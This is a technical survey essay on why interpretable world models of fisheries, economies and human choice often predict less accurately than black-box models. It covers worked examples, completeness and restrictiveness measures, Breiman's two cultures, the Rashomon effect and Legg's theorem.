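# Interpretability and predictive accuracy in learned world models of people, economies and ecosystems

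## World models, interpretability and predictive accuracy

A world model predicts how the state of an environment changes over time and in response to actions. Economists write such models for national economies, and ecologists write them for fish stocks and forests. In machine learning, the term usually means a neural network that has learned to make these predictions from recorded experience. People use the term loosely even there, but the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires the predicted future to depend on what the agent does, which excludes programs that only generate plausible video of the future.

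Human-readable models of people, economies and ecosystems often predict less accurately than models that humans cannot read. This matters for vetting an AI system's actions before it takes them, because a system that acts among people needs predictions that are both accurate and checkable. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose vetting actions against a world model that people can trust, but they concede that there may be a "fundamental trade-off between interpretability and predictive accuracy" where the model must cover human behaviour.

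### One fish stock, two models

Take a manager who decides each year how many fish a fleet may catch. The state is the stock, $s_t$, measured by weight. The action is the catch, $h_t$. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, set up the quota problem in this way, and what remains to supply is the rule that gives next year's stock. Fisheries science has a classic one, the logistic equation:

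$$s_{t+1} = s_t + r\,s_t\left(1 - \frac{s_t}{K}\right) - h_t$$

The logistic growth equation has two parameters. The growth rate $r$ sets how fast a small stock multiplies without crowding, and the carrying capacity $K$ is the largest stock the waters can support. Growth peaks when the stock is half of $K$, as *Mid-term bio-economic optimization of multi-species fisheries* (2025) notes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with $r = 0.4$ and $K = 10$. At a stock of 5, yearly growth is 0.4 × 5 × 0.5 = 1, so a catch of 1 leaves the stock unchanged. A catch of 1.5 exceeds growth at any stock size, so a reader can tell from the equation alone that it will eventually empty the fishery. Starting from a full stock of 10, this takes about fifteen steps.

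Now replace the rule with a small neural network:

$$s_{t+1} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{50} v_j\,\varphi\left(w_j s_t + u_j h_t + c_j\right)$$

Each of the fifty "neurons" takes a weighted sum of the stock and the catch and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The network then adds up the results. It has 201 adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the predicted stocks match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a network with a single layer of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range if it has enough neurons. So it can take the logistic shape, as well as shapes that no choice of $r$ and $K$ will produce, such as one where the stock dies out once it falls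 below some threshold. But none of the 201 numbers is a growth rate, and the manager has to run the network to find out whether a catch of 1.5 is sustainable.

The equation is a hand-built model, meaning that people wrote its form from theory and left at most a few parameters to estimate from data. Even two parameters can be hard to fit. *Assessing of a portion of the Pacific Thunnus albacares stock* (2017), a study of yellowfin tuna around Hawaii, calls $r$ and $K$ "notoriously difficult to estimate". The equation is also a mechanistic model, since its terms stand for the real processes of breeding, crowding and fishing. The network is a learned model, whose structure or many parameters come from fitting data. A hybrid model keeps some of the theory and learns the rest. For example, it could subtract the catch as the equation does, but use a network for the growth curve.

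Some authors reserve the name "world model" for the learned and hybrid kinds, as the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) does. The wider usage, which includes equation-based models, seems better here. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, points out that macroeconomists' equation-based models of how households, firms and policy makers respond to one another also have a state, an action and a transition rule.

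### What "interpretable" means

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word covered several ideas. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept".

In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can hold all of it in mind and work through every step from input to prediction in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. The logistic equation easily meets this standard. A model's size matters more than its type. A linear formula with thousands of inputs fails, as does a very deep decision tree, while a compact neural network might do better than either.

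Decomposability is a looser sense of interpretability, in which each part of the model must mean something. Models too large for anyone to hold in their head can meet this standard. The European Central Bank's New Area-Wide Model has 230 variables, yet an economist can say what each equation describes. But the meaning assigned to a part can be wrong. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who read that weight as the effect of vaccination would be mistaken.

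Interpretability also helps people audit a model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom, at level 1, while level 3 calls for causal models "fully audited by human domain experts". An auditor wants to find the assumptions, judge whether they are true, and know where the model stops applying, none of which requires doing the arithmetic by hand.

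Finally, some methods leave the model opaque and explain its predictions after the fact. A second program may give a reason in words, or a heat map may mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. Lipton warns that these explanations can mislead. A program that learns to imitate human explanations may give plausible reasons that do not describe how the model made its prediction, and changing one pixel may greatly change the heat map.

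From here on, an interpretable model is one whose workings a competent person can follow, check and use to predict its output, which is roughly decomposability plus audit. The person may need a week and a computer to do this. An after-the-fact explanation does not make a model interpretable on its own, because the person is then checking the explanation rather than the model. A black-box model is one that makes predictions in a way people cannot in practice follow. Interpretability does not depend simply on who or what built the model. A three-term formula that an algorithm found in data can be easy to read, while a hand-written simulation with ten thousand interacting rules may be too complex for its own programmers to follow.

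### Scoring predictions

A flexible enough model can reproduce the past by memorising it. Modellers therefore hide part of the data, fit the model to the rest and score it on the hidden part. This score is called held-out accuracy. In a common variant, cross-validation, they split the data into several portions, hide each in turn and average the scores.

Root-mean-square error, one of two scores that recur in this literature, suits predictions that are single numbers. It is the square root of the average squared error. If a model's estimates of a fish stock are off by 1, 1 and 5 thousand tonnes in three years, the squared errors average 9 and the score is 3 thousand tonnes. The plain average error is lower, at 2.3 thousand tonnes, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

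Log-likelihood suits predictions that come as probabilities. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, summed over all the cases, and higher is better. If the stock collapses, a model that had put the chance of collapse at 0.8 scores −0.22 for that year, one that had put it at 0.1 scores −2.30, and one that had ruled it out scores minus infinity. In *Theory as Data Compression*, Cueva (2026) interprets log-likelihood with its sign reversed as the length of the message needed to record the data using the model as a code, so a model that predicts well also compresses well.

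Both scores measure performance on data like the data the modeller already had. Suppose the stock was between 6 and 10 in every year of the manager's records. The hidden years then fall in that range too, so a network can predict them well and still be useless at a stock of 2. Statisticians call a difference between the conditions a model was fitted to and those it is used in a distribution shift. The logistic equation predicts growth of 0.64 at a stock of 2, which is right if the theory holds there, but wrong if fish that scarce have trouble finding mates.

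Xu found that neural networks trained on simulated economies predicted well in ordinary conditions, but under shocks five standard deviations from normal their error rose to as much as forty times its usual level. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of theory, because a theoretical model generated the economies and so its equations were guaranteed to hold, which they are not in any real economy.

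Actions are themselves a source of shift, which is a particular difficulty for world models. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of how an environment responds to any action from a model of what happens while a particular agent keeps behaving as it does. Records made under one quota policy may support only the second kind of model. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as having a lower risk of death. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that shift will occur, since the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

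Better forecasts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) simulated a fishery whose manager wanted both a good catch and a healthy population of cormorants. One model forecast the bass and the cormorants accurately, but the policy derived from it achieved only 38% of the attainable benefit. The policy from a model with much worse forecasts came close to the maximum. A simpler example in the same paper shows how this happens. The growth curve in the less accurate model was far from the true one, but it led to almost the same quotas. Accuracy is still worth measuring, but it matters most where it would change a decision.

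### Completeness

An error score on its own is hard to read, because some things are less predictable than others. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, observe that being right 55% of the time about whether a share price will rise or fall is a striking success, whereas the same figure for the movement of the Earth would be dismal. They propose asking how much of the achievable improvement a model delivers:

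$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{model error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{best achievable error}}$$

The baseline is a naive rule, such as "next year's stock will equal this year's". If the baseline has an error of 100, the model 60 and the best possible predictor 40, the model has removed 40 of the 60 removable points of error, so its completeness is 67%. No model with the same inputs can get the error below 40. A modeller would therefore gain more from looking for a better theory at 67% completeness, and from measuring something new at 98%.

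The hard part of measuring completeness is estimating the best achievable error. In a laboratory, many people can face the same choice, so a table of the average response to each choice predicts about as well as anything could. Fudenberg and colleagues use such tables and find that the leading theory of risky choice is 95% complete in their data. A fishery has only one history and is rarely in the same state twice, so researchers have to use a flexible learning algorithm as a stand-in for the best predictor. If the algorithm falls short of the true limit, the theory looks more complete than it is. Completeness also depends on the inputs and the dataset, so changing the lotteries in the experiment changes the figure.

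### Restrictiveness

High completeness can mean either that a theory has found the right structure or that it would have fitted anything. A network with enough neurons and data will score well on almost any pattern, so its success is poor evidence for any specific claim about how fish breed or how people choose.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure the difference by fitting models to made-up data. They generate random patterns of behaviour that satisfy only basic assumptions, such as that people prefer more money to less, and find the model's closest fit to each one. The model's restrictiveness is the error of that fit divided by the error of a naive rule, averaged over all the patterns. A score of 0 means that the model can match every pattern, and 1 means that it does no better than the naive rule. The logistic equation can produce only parabolas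 that start at zero, so it would fit most conceivable growth curves poorly, while the fifty-neuron network would fit nearly all of them.

Liang reports a restrictiveness of only 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries for a common three-parameter version of prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The theory's flexibility may explain much of its excellent fit on these lotteries. It rules out more on lotteries with more outcomes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence for it.

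Counting parameters cannot replace this exercise. Cueva compares two theories of risky choice that have two parameters each. In expected utility, both parameters shape the same curve, and their effects largely overlap. In the other theory, they control separate features of how people distort probabilities. On Cueva's index of flexibility, expected utility scores 1.88 and the other theory 5.12. When Cueva simulated noisy choices from expected utility and applied two standard criteria that penalise only the number of parameters, they selected the true theory 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

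These measures all fit the parameters to the data, which may be unfair to theories, because an economist who holds prospect theory also has a fair idea of the usual parameter values. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, counts those values as part of the theory and scores the predictions made with them, without refitting to the new data. For the three theories of risky choice in that study, the equations alone exclude little conceivable behaviour, and the customary parameter values exclude most of what is left. With the values included, the trade-off between fitting well and ruling things out disappears, since prospect theory rules out about as much as its closest rival in restrictiveness and predicts far better. Similarly, the fishery's logistic equation is compatible with a wide range of futures when $r$ is left open. Once a biologist has said what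 $r$ should be for tuna, the equation is compatible with far fewer futures and is much easier to refute.

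## Why interpretable models often predict less well, and when they do not

A theory that rules out many patterns has fewer ways to match the pattern that the world actually produces. This is the main reason why interpretable models tend to predict less well. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state the idea in a form that works for almost any definition of interpretability. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models that a learning algorithm could choose, and let $\mathcal{H}_I$ be the ones among them that people judge interpretable. Write $R(h)$ for the expected error of model $h$ on new data. Every member of $\mathcal{H}_I$ is also in $\mathcal{H}$, so

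$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h) \;\ge\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)$$

The best interpretable model may match the best model overall, but it cannot beat it.

A one-parameter version of expected utility, which Liang uses as an example, shows how an interpretable model can lose accuracy. A person with risk parameter $\alpha$ values a chance $p$ of winning $z$ dollars at $p^{1/\alpha} z$. Someone who values a 50% chance of $100 at $25 has $\alpha = 0.5$, so the formula values a 5% chance of $100 at 25 cents. But people often overrate small probabilities, and the same person might pay $2 for that chance. No value of $\alpha$ would then fit both answers, though a neural network could.

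A learning algorithm picks the model that best fits a limited sample, which may not be the model that predicts best. In a large set of models, some fit the sample by luck. A smaller set of interpretable models contains fewer of these lucky fits, so the one the algorithm picks may predict better than the flexible model it would otherwise have picked.

### Noise, misfit and estimation error

The expected squared error of a fitted model has three parts. Noise, $s$, is the variation that no model with the same inputs could predict. Misfit, $b$, is how far the best model in the permitted set falls short of the best possible predictor. Estimation error is the cost of having to choose from a finite sample. In ordinary linear regression with $p$ parameters and $n$ observations it is roughly $ps/n$, so

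$$\text{expected error} \approx s + b + \frac{p\,s}{n}$$

The choice of model affects only the last two terms, which together make up the excess error. Suppose an interpretable model has 5 parameters and a misfit of 0.10, while a flexible one has 500 parameters and no misfit. Their excess errors are equal when $0.10 + 5s/n = 500s/n$, which gives $n = 4{,}950\,s$. With a noise variance of $s = 1$, the flexible model needs 4,950 observations to match the interpretable one, and with $s = 4$ it needs 19,800.

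| Observations | Interpretable, s = 1 | Flexible, s = 1 | Interpretable, s = 4 | Flexible, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.500 | 0.120 | 2.000 |
| 4,950 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.404 |
| 19,800 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.020 |

More data favours the flexible model because it reduces estimation error but not misfit, while more noise favours the simple model. Noise also makes misfit harder to see in total error than in completeness. With unlimited data, the interpretable model's total error is 10% higher than the flexible model's when $s = 1$, but only 2.5% higher when $s = 4$.

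The formula is only a rough guide for neural networks, since the number of parameters measures flexibility poorly. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a very large set of models may have a small effective capacity on the data at hand, in which case restricting the set helps little. They also describe a case in which the flexible set can have lower estimation error too. Up to constants, the usual bound on overfitting shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the capacity of the set and $n$ is the number of observations. If the set contains a nearly perfect classifier, the bound can shrink much faster, like $C/n$. With 10,000 observations, a flexible set of capacity 100 that contains such a classifier would have a bound of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for an interpretable set of capacity 4 that does not contain one.

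Requiring a model to be interpretable can also make an accurate one harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)", where each letter is a yes-or-no fact about a case. People can read these rules easily, but no algorithm can reliably learn an accurate one in a reasonable time as the number of facts grows, unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, and most theorists believe they are different. The same rule can also be written as a long list of conditions such as "A or C or E", all of which must hold. Algorithms can learn these lists quickly, although they need more data, and 20 facts give 64,000 possible conditions. The short rule is as accurate as the list, but algorithms can find only the list in a reasonable time, and it is too long to read easily. Failing to find a good interpretable model is therefore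 weak evidence that none exists.

### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known argument for putting accuracy first is the statistician Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which divided the profession into two cultures. Data modellers assume an equation with random noise, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on data not used to fit it. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

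Breiman objected that data modellers present what they learn about their model's mechanism as if it were about nature's. The usual tests of fit offer little protection against this mistake. In a simulated problem with seven variables, standard tests failed to reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Having experts read a world model may therefore not make it safe, because they could understand every step of a model that is wrong about the world.

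Breiman compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred trees, with some randomness in each, and combines their predictions by vote. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten datasets. It cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising letters, and from 5.9% to 2.9% in classifying breast tumours. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. Because accuracy seemed to require complexity, he advised modellers to seek accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards.

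The size of the gap varied a lot, mostly as the error formula would suggest. On a diabetes dataset, where even the forest got 24.2% of cases wrong, the single tree was barely worse at 25.3%. A small set of glass samples was an exception. The forest's error was also high there, at 22.0%, but it beat the tree by more than eight points.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's comparison was unfair to interpretable models. CART, the program that grew the single trees, does not search for the best tree, so a good tree may exist even though CART did not find one. Breiman also thought of simple models mainly as linear formulas and CART trees, whereas Rudin includes optimised trees and generalised additive models. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can inspect one curve at a time.

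Bruce Hoadley, one of the original commentators, had already made this case from experience designing credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. Hoadley found that every model with between 27 and 36 inputs did equally well on the test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the norm, at least for problems with noisy outcomes, and more recent experiments on FICO data also found no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. But Rudin accepts that neural networks are better on problems with little noise.

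### Many good models

Breiman had noticed that formulas using different inputs often predict almost equally well, which helps to explain Hoadley's result. A modeller who wants a linear formula using five of 30 possible inputs has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and often many of these have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

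Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the effect to argue that accurate simple models are common. They define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is within some small margin $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted models, $\hat{L}$ is the training error and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest training error. The Rashomon ratio is the share of $\mathcal{F}$ that belongs to the Rashomon set. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains some simple models, although this is guaranteed only under extra assumptions about how well simple models can approximate complex ones. The set's size is usually hard to measure directly, but running several standard algorithms can give a hint.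 If they all perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large, and it is worth looking for an interpretable model in it.

The researchers also made their models gradually more complex on 52 datasets and found the same pattern on every one. At first, the training error fell and the Rashomon ratio stayed level or rose. After a certain point, the error fell little further and the ratio dropped. That point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

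Many datasets have many good models, which *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces to noise in the outcomes. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on unrecorded events, such as finding a job. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of the time. The variance of an error that is either 0 or 1 is $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the error rate, so it rises from about 0.05 to 0.18. The main term in the paper's bound on overfitting grows with the square root of this variance, so it nearly doubles.

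A careful analyst will see the overfitting in cross-validation and switch to a smaller set of models. In experiments on real datasets, the trees selected by cross-validation became shallower as more noise was added. A larger share of the models in this smaller set perform nearly as well as its best member, a pattern found on 19 datasets, so an even simpler model may do just as well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents this process as one explanation of why the Rashomon effect is so common in real data.

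This explains well why simple models predict about as well as complex ones in criminal justice, medicine and lending. But how noisy an outcome is depends on the inputs. If a lender could see every transaction in a borrower's account, some of what now looks like chance would become predictable, though perhaps only with a complex model. The result also depends on a limited sample, since with enough data the analyst would have no reason to choose the smaller set.

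Semenova and colleagues show that models with near-best accuracy tend to disagree more about individual cases as noise increases. So the noise that lets a simple model match the accuracy of a complex one also lets it match other simple models that make different predictions. This is another difficulty for world models, because two fishery models may be equally accurate on the manager's records and still disagree about the effects of a quota that nobody has tried.

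### The 70% claim

INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) summarises a May 2023 *Harvard Business Review* comparison of many algorithms on nearly 100 datasets. A later adaptation, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, reports the main finding that for almost 70% of the datasets, a more explainable model "could be used without sacrificing accuracy".

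The underlying study, by the same researchers and Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp, was published in the *Journal of Big Data* and reported almost the reverse. The best black box beat the best interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). The interpretable models tied or won on the other 28, about 31%. The popular articles may have inverted the figure, or they may have counted small losses as no loss. The study gives some support to the second explanation, since it found that the difference was small on most datasets and very large on a few. The interpretable models also won by a wide margin on a few datasets.

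The study tested interpretable models fairly severely. It limited each decision tree, rule list or linear formula to seven elements, because psychologists have estimated that people can hold about seven items in mind. Hoadley's scorecard would have exceeded this limit, although a competent person could check it in an afternoon. With a looser limit, the interpretable models would probably have matched or beaten the black boxes more often. The study also did not try additive models of the kind that Rudin recommends. But the black boxes were not especially strong either. They were mainly random forests, support vector machines (which separate classes by drawing a boundary in a transformed space) and neural networks with a single hidden layer.

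The study also found that black boxes had the largest advantage where a straight boundary could not separate the classes. A higher proportion of irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model, but lowered it more for black boxes, which agrees with Semenova and colleagues' account. On tabular data, some loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model seems to be common and usually small, but occasionally too large to ignore.

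### From tables to world models

In a typical data table, each row is a separate case and each column is something a person has already decided to measure. Prediction is usually harder for world models because they must predict many steps ahead, often for many agents who respond to one another, and sometimes from raw images or sound.

A model that predicts many steps ahead uses its own predictions as inputs, so an error in one year carries over into the next. Whether the error then grows or fades depends on the system. In the logistic fishery with $r = 0.4$ and $K = 10$, a small error in the stock is multiplied each year by about $1 + r - 2rs_t/K$. Near a full stock of 10 this factor is 0.6, and the error fades. At a stock of 2 it is 1.24, so the error more than doubles in four years if the stock stays at that level. An interpretable model with a small misfit may therefore be adequate for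 a healthy stock and poor for one near collapse. But a flexible model's estimation errors grow in the same way, and its training data may include few stocks that low.

Models that do well on tabular data often have difficulty with interactions between agents. An additive model leaves interactions out unless the modeller adds them. Hoadley found that adding interactions to the credit scorecard did not help, but one borrower's default has little effect on whether another repays. In a market or a food web, interactions are much of what a model has to predict, and a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. A theory can limit the number of parameters by assuming that all the agents follow the same rule, so that five parameters describe all of them. Whether such a theory predicts better than a flexible model depends on how close that assumption is to the truth.

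Raw observations are the clearest obstacle for interpretable models. A single pixel in a sonar image of a fish shoal means nothing on its own, so a readable formula has nothing to refer to. INSEAD Knowledge concedes that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for images, audio and video, and Rudin makes a similar concession about low-noise data. In Breiman's results on images of handwritten digits, the single tree misclassified 17.1%, against 6.2% for the forest and 5.1% for a neural network that engineers had built for the task. Someone who wants an interpretable world model may have to use a black box to count the fish in the image and keep only the model of the stock readable.

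The amount of data matters as much as its form. Seventy-five years of quarterly figures for an economy come to 300 observations. With that many observations, the interpretable model in the worked example with $s = 1$ would have an excess error of 0.117 and the flexible one 1.667. A company that records millions of customers' choices has data far beyond the crossing point, where the flexible model predicts better. There is a similar threshold in the number of trials a small network needs before it beats a cognitive model. These comparisons assume that the new data resemble the old, and theories sometimes transfer to new settings better than black boxes do.

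### Legg's theorem on general predictors

So far the argument has been about individual problems. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that, in one precise sense, a single method that can learn to predict any environment cannot be simple.

Legg considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. Such a program learns to predict a sequence if, after some finite number of digits, it never makes another mistake. The complexity $K$ of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes the same predictions. Let $P_n$ be the set of predictors that can learn every computable sequence of complexity at most $n$. Then, for some constant $c$ that does not depend on $n$ or $p$,

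$$\text{for every } n: \quad p \in P_n \;\Rightarrow\; K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity $n$ must have a complexity of at least about $n$. For any predictor, we can construct a sequence in which every term is the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is wrong at every step, so it never learns this sequence. But a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and flipping its answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with complexity well below $n$ therefore fails on some sequence with complexity below $n$.

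The theorem concerns predictors that succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences designed to make predictors fail. It does not show that a good world model of any one environment, such as an economy, must be complicated. Legg also proves that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses zero will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complex its beginning.

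Another of Legg's results further limits the theorem's practical relevance. A single predictor of fixed size can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first $n$ digits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, once $n is large enough. It does this by trying out all short programs, which would take far too long in practice. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute therefore require a complex predictor. If a fishery's behaviour can be simulated in a reasonable time, predicting it does not require one.

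The complexity $K(p)$ in the theorem also covers only what the predictor contains before it receives any data. A training program of a few hundred lines can produce a network with billions of parameters, but those parameters come from the data, so they add nothing to $K(p)$. Legg's theorem limits how simple a universal learner can be, which leaves open whether the model it learns for one environment can be readable.

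Legg also concludes that, above a certain $n$, no proof within a given formal system can establish that any particular predictor belongs to $P_n$. Legg puts this threshold on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system. The result rules out proofs of very general predictive power, but not proofs of narrower properties, such as that a given fishery model never predicts a negative stock.

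### The price of interpretability

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) defines the price as the accuracy that a modeller gives up to get a more interpretable model. To measure it, the paper proposes building models in a sequence of steps, each of which a person can understand. For a linear model, one natural choice of steps leads to the familiar idea that a model with fewer inputs is easier to interpret, and other choices give other measures. In the worked example with $s = 1$, the price of choosing the 5-parameter model is close to 0.10 when data are plentiful. With 1,000 observations it is −0.395, because the interpretable model is the more accurate of the two.

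Even when interpretability reduces predictive accuracy, people do not necessarily have to choose between accurate decisions and the things they want interpretability for, such as safety or accountability. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, agrees that a formal trade-off exists whenever no sufficiently accurate model is also interpretable. But that trade-off concerns a model's score on a dataset, which is usually not what people value.

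A model may predict the wrong quantity. Fazelpour describes a health-care model that used patients' medical spending to estimate their medical needs. Spending was a particularly poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so predicting spending more accurately did not necessarily mean predicting need better. Measures of interpretability can also fail to measure what they are meant to. In one case, people trusted predictions less after they learned that a simple decision tree had made them.

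Many models also advise a person who makes the final decision. A doctor who understands a slightly less accurate model may be better at combining its advice with facts missing from the model, and may therefore make fewer mistakes than with a more accurate black box. Fazelpour cites research on teams finding that the best group does not always include the best individuals. This argument has less force for a world model that vets an AI system's actions automatically, because there may be no person at each decision to correct the model's errors.

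A similar effect can appear when developers update a model. Its average accuracy may improve while it starts to make mistakes on cases where users had learned to rely on it. Developers can avoid this by allowing only updates that fit users' understanding of the model. They then give up some accuracy on the test data, but users may make better decisions with the model and keep using it for longer. Fazelpour does not claim that this removes all conflicts between values, and notes that looking at the whole system often reveals new ones.

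## Predicting human behaviour

Prospect theory predicts how people value simple lotteries almost as well as any model could. Fudenberg and colleagues used data from 179 students in Zurich, who stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes. Predicting that everyone would name the lottery's average payout gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Expected utility lowered this to 99.67, and prospect theory lowered it to 67.38. A table of the average answer to each lottery, which is close to the best achievable, reached 65.58. Expected utility is therefore 11% complete and prospect theory 95% complete, meaning that they achieve those shares of the table's reduction in error.

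Prospect theory is so flexible on such lotteries, with a restrictiveness of only 0.28, that it removes about 70% of the naive rule's error even when the answers are random. But Fudenberg and colleagues found that a less flexible version keeps most of the fit. One of the theory's three parameters controls how value rises with money, and the other two control how probabilities are weighted. Fixing the first lowers completeness on lotteries with gains from 95% to 91%, while restrictiveness rises from 0.29 (their early estimate) to 0.49. Completeness fell further when Einsiedler took all the parameter values from earlier studies instead of fitting them. The theory then kept 66% of the fitted version's completeness, so about a third of it came from fitting.

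Newer AI improves little on prospect theory for these lotteries. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) compared prospect theory with language models and with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on synthetic tables to fill in new ones. The two-parameter version of prospect theory was nearly as complete as any of them and much more restrictive. A language model that predicted the answers directly was almost exactly as complete as one that wrote and ran code, but the one that used code was much less restrictive.

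Theories of other behaviour are often much less complete, as these results from Fudenberg and colleagues and from Liang show:

| Task | Kind of theory | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| First move in a game, where one move is much the best against random play | Players reason a few steps ahead | 97% |
| Valuing a two-outcome lottery | Prospect theory | 95% |
| First move in a game with no obviously bad moves | Players reason a few steps ahead | 68% |
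| Moves in a game played repeatedly | Players learn from experience | about 30% |
| Making up a random series of coin flips | People expect heads to follow a run of tails | 24% |

Liang adds that theories are also far from complete for lotteries with unknown probabilities, but nearly complete for the average rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has found a rule that separates the two groups of tasks. In the tasks in the two lowest rows, though, what people do next depends on a sequence of earlier events, which these theories may summarise too crudely.

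### Relaxing the theories step by step

People's choices between two gambles are harder to predict than the value they place on one. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained each model on about 9,000 pairs to predict $P(A)$, the share of choices that go to gamble A, and tested it on about 1,000 others.

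They began with expected utility, which gives each gamble a value and makes the higher-valued one more popular:

$$V(A) = \sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i \qquad\qquad P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta V(A)}}{e^{\eta V(A)} + e^{\eta V(B)}}$$

Here $x_i$ is a payoff, $p_i$ is its probability, and $\eta$ measures how consistently people choose the gamble with the higher value. Economists usually pick a simple formula for the utility function $u$. Peterson and colleagues let a neural network learn its shape, so any remaining error came from the structure of the theory and not from a poor choice of curve. They then removed one constraint at a time:

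| Model | What it allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | Any utility function $u(x_i)$ | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | Also any distortion of probabilities, $\pi(p_i)$ | 82.33% |
| Value-based network | Any value for a gamble, computed from that gamble alone | between its neighbours |
| Context-dependent network | Any function of both gambles together | 84.81% |

Accuracy is the share of problems in which the model predicts the gamble that most participants favour. The paper reports the value-based network's result as squared error. By that measure, the network improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility, and allowing context brought the largest improvement.

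The last step matters because valuing each option separately makes some choice probabilities determine others. Suppose 70% of people choose A over B, and 70% choose B over C. The odds are 7 to 3 both times, so under the formula above the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, which means 84% choose A. But if C is A with every prize reduced, people can see at once that A is better, and perhaps 95% will choose it. Separate values cannot produce all three percentages. Gambles like this, in which one option is plainly better, were among those where the theories and the unconstrained network differed most.

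Peterson and colleagues used these differences to build a more readable model, the mixture of theories. It has two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities, and small networks set the blend for each problem. When one gamble is plainly better, the model predicts a fixed rate of mistakes. Its accuracy was 84.15%, close to the unconstrained network's, and it needed less data. A reader can plot the four curves and recognise familiar ideas such as loss aversion, although the networks that blend the curves are still opaque.

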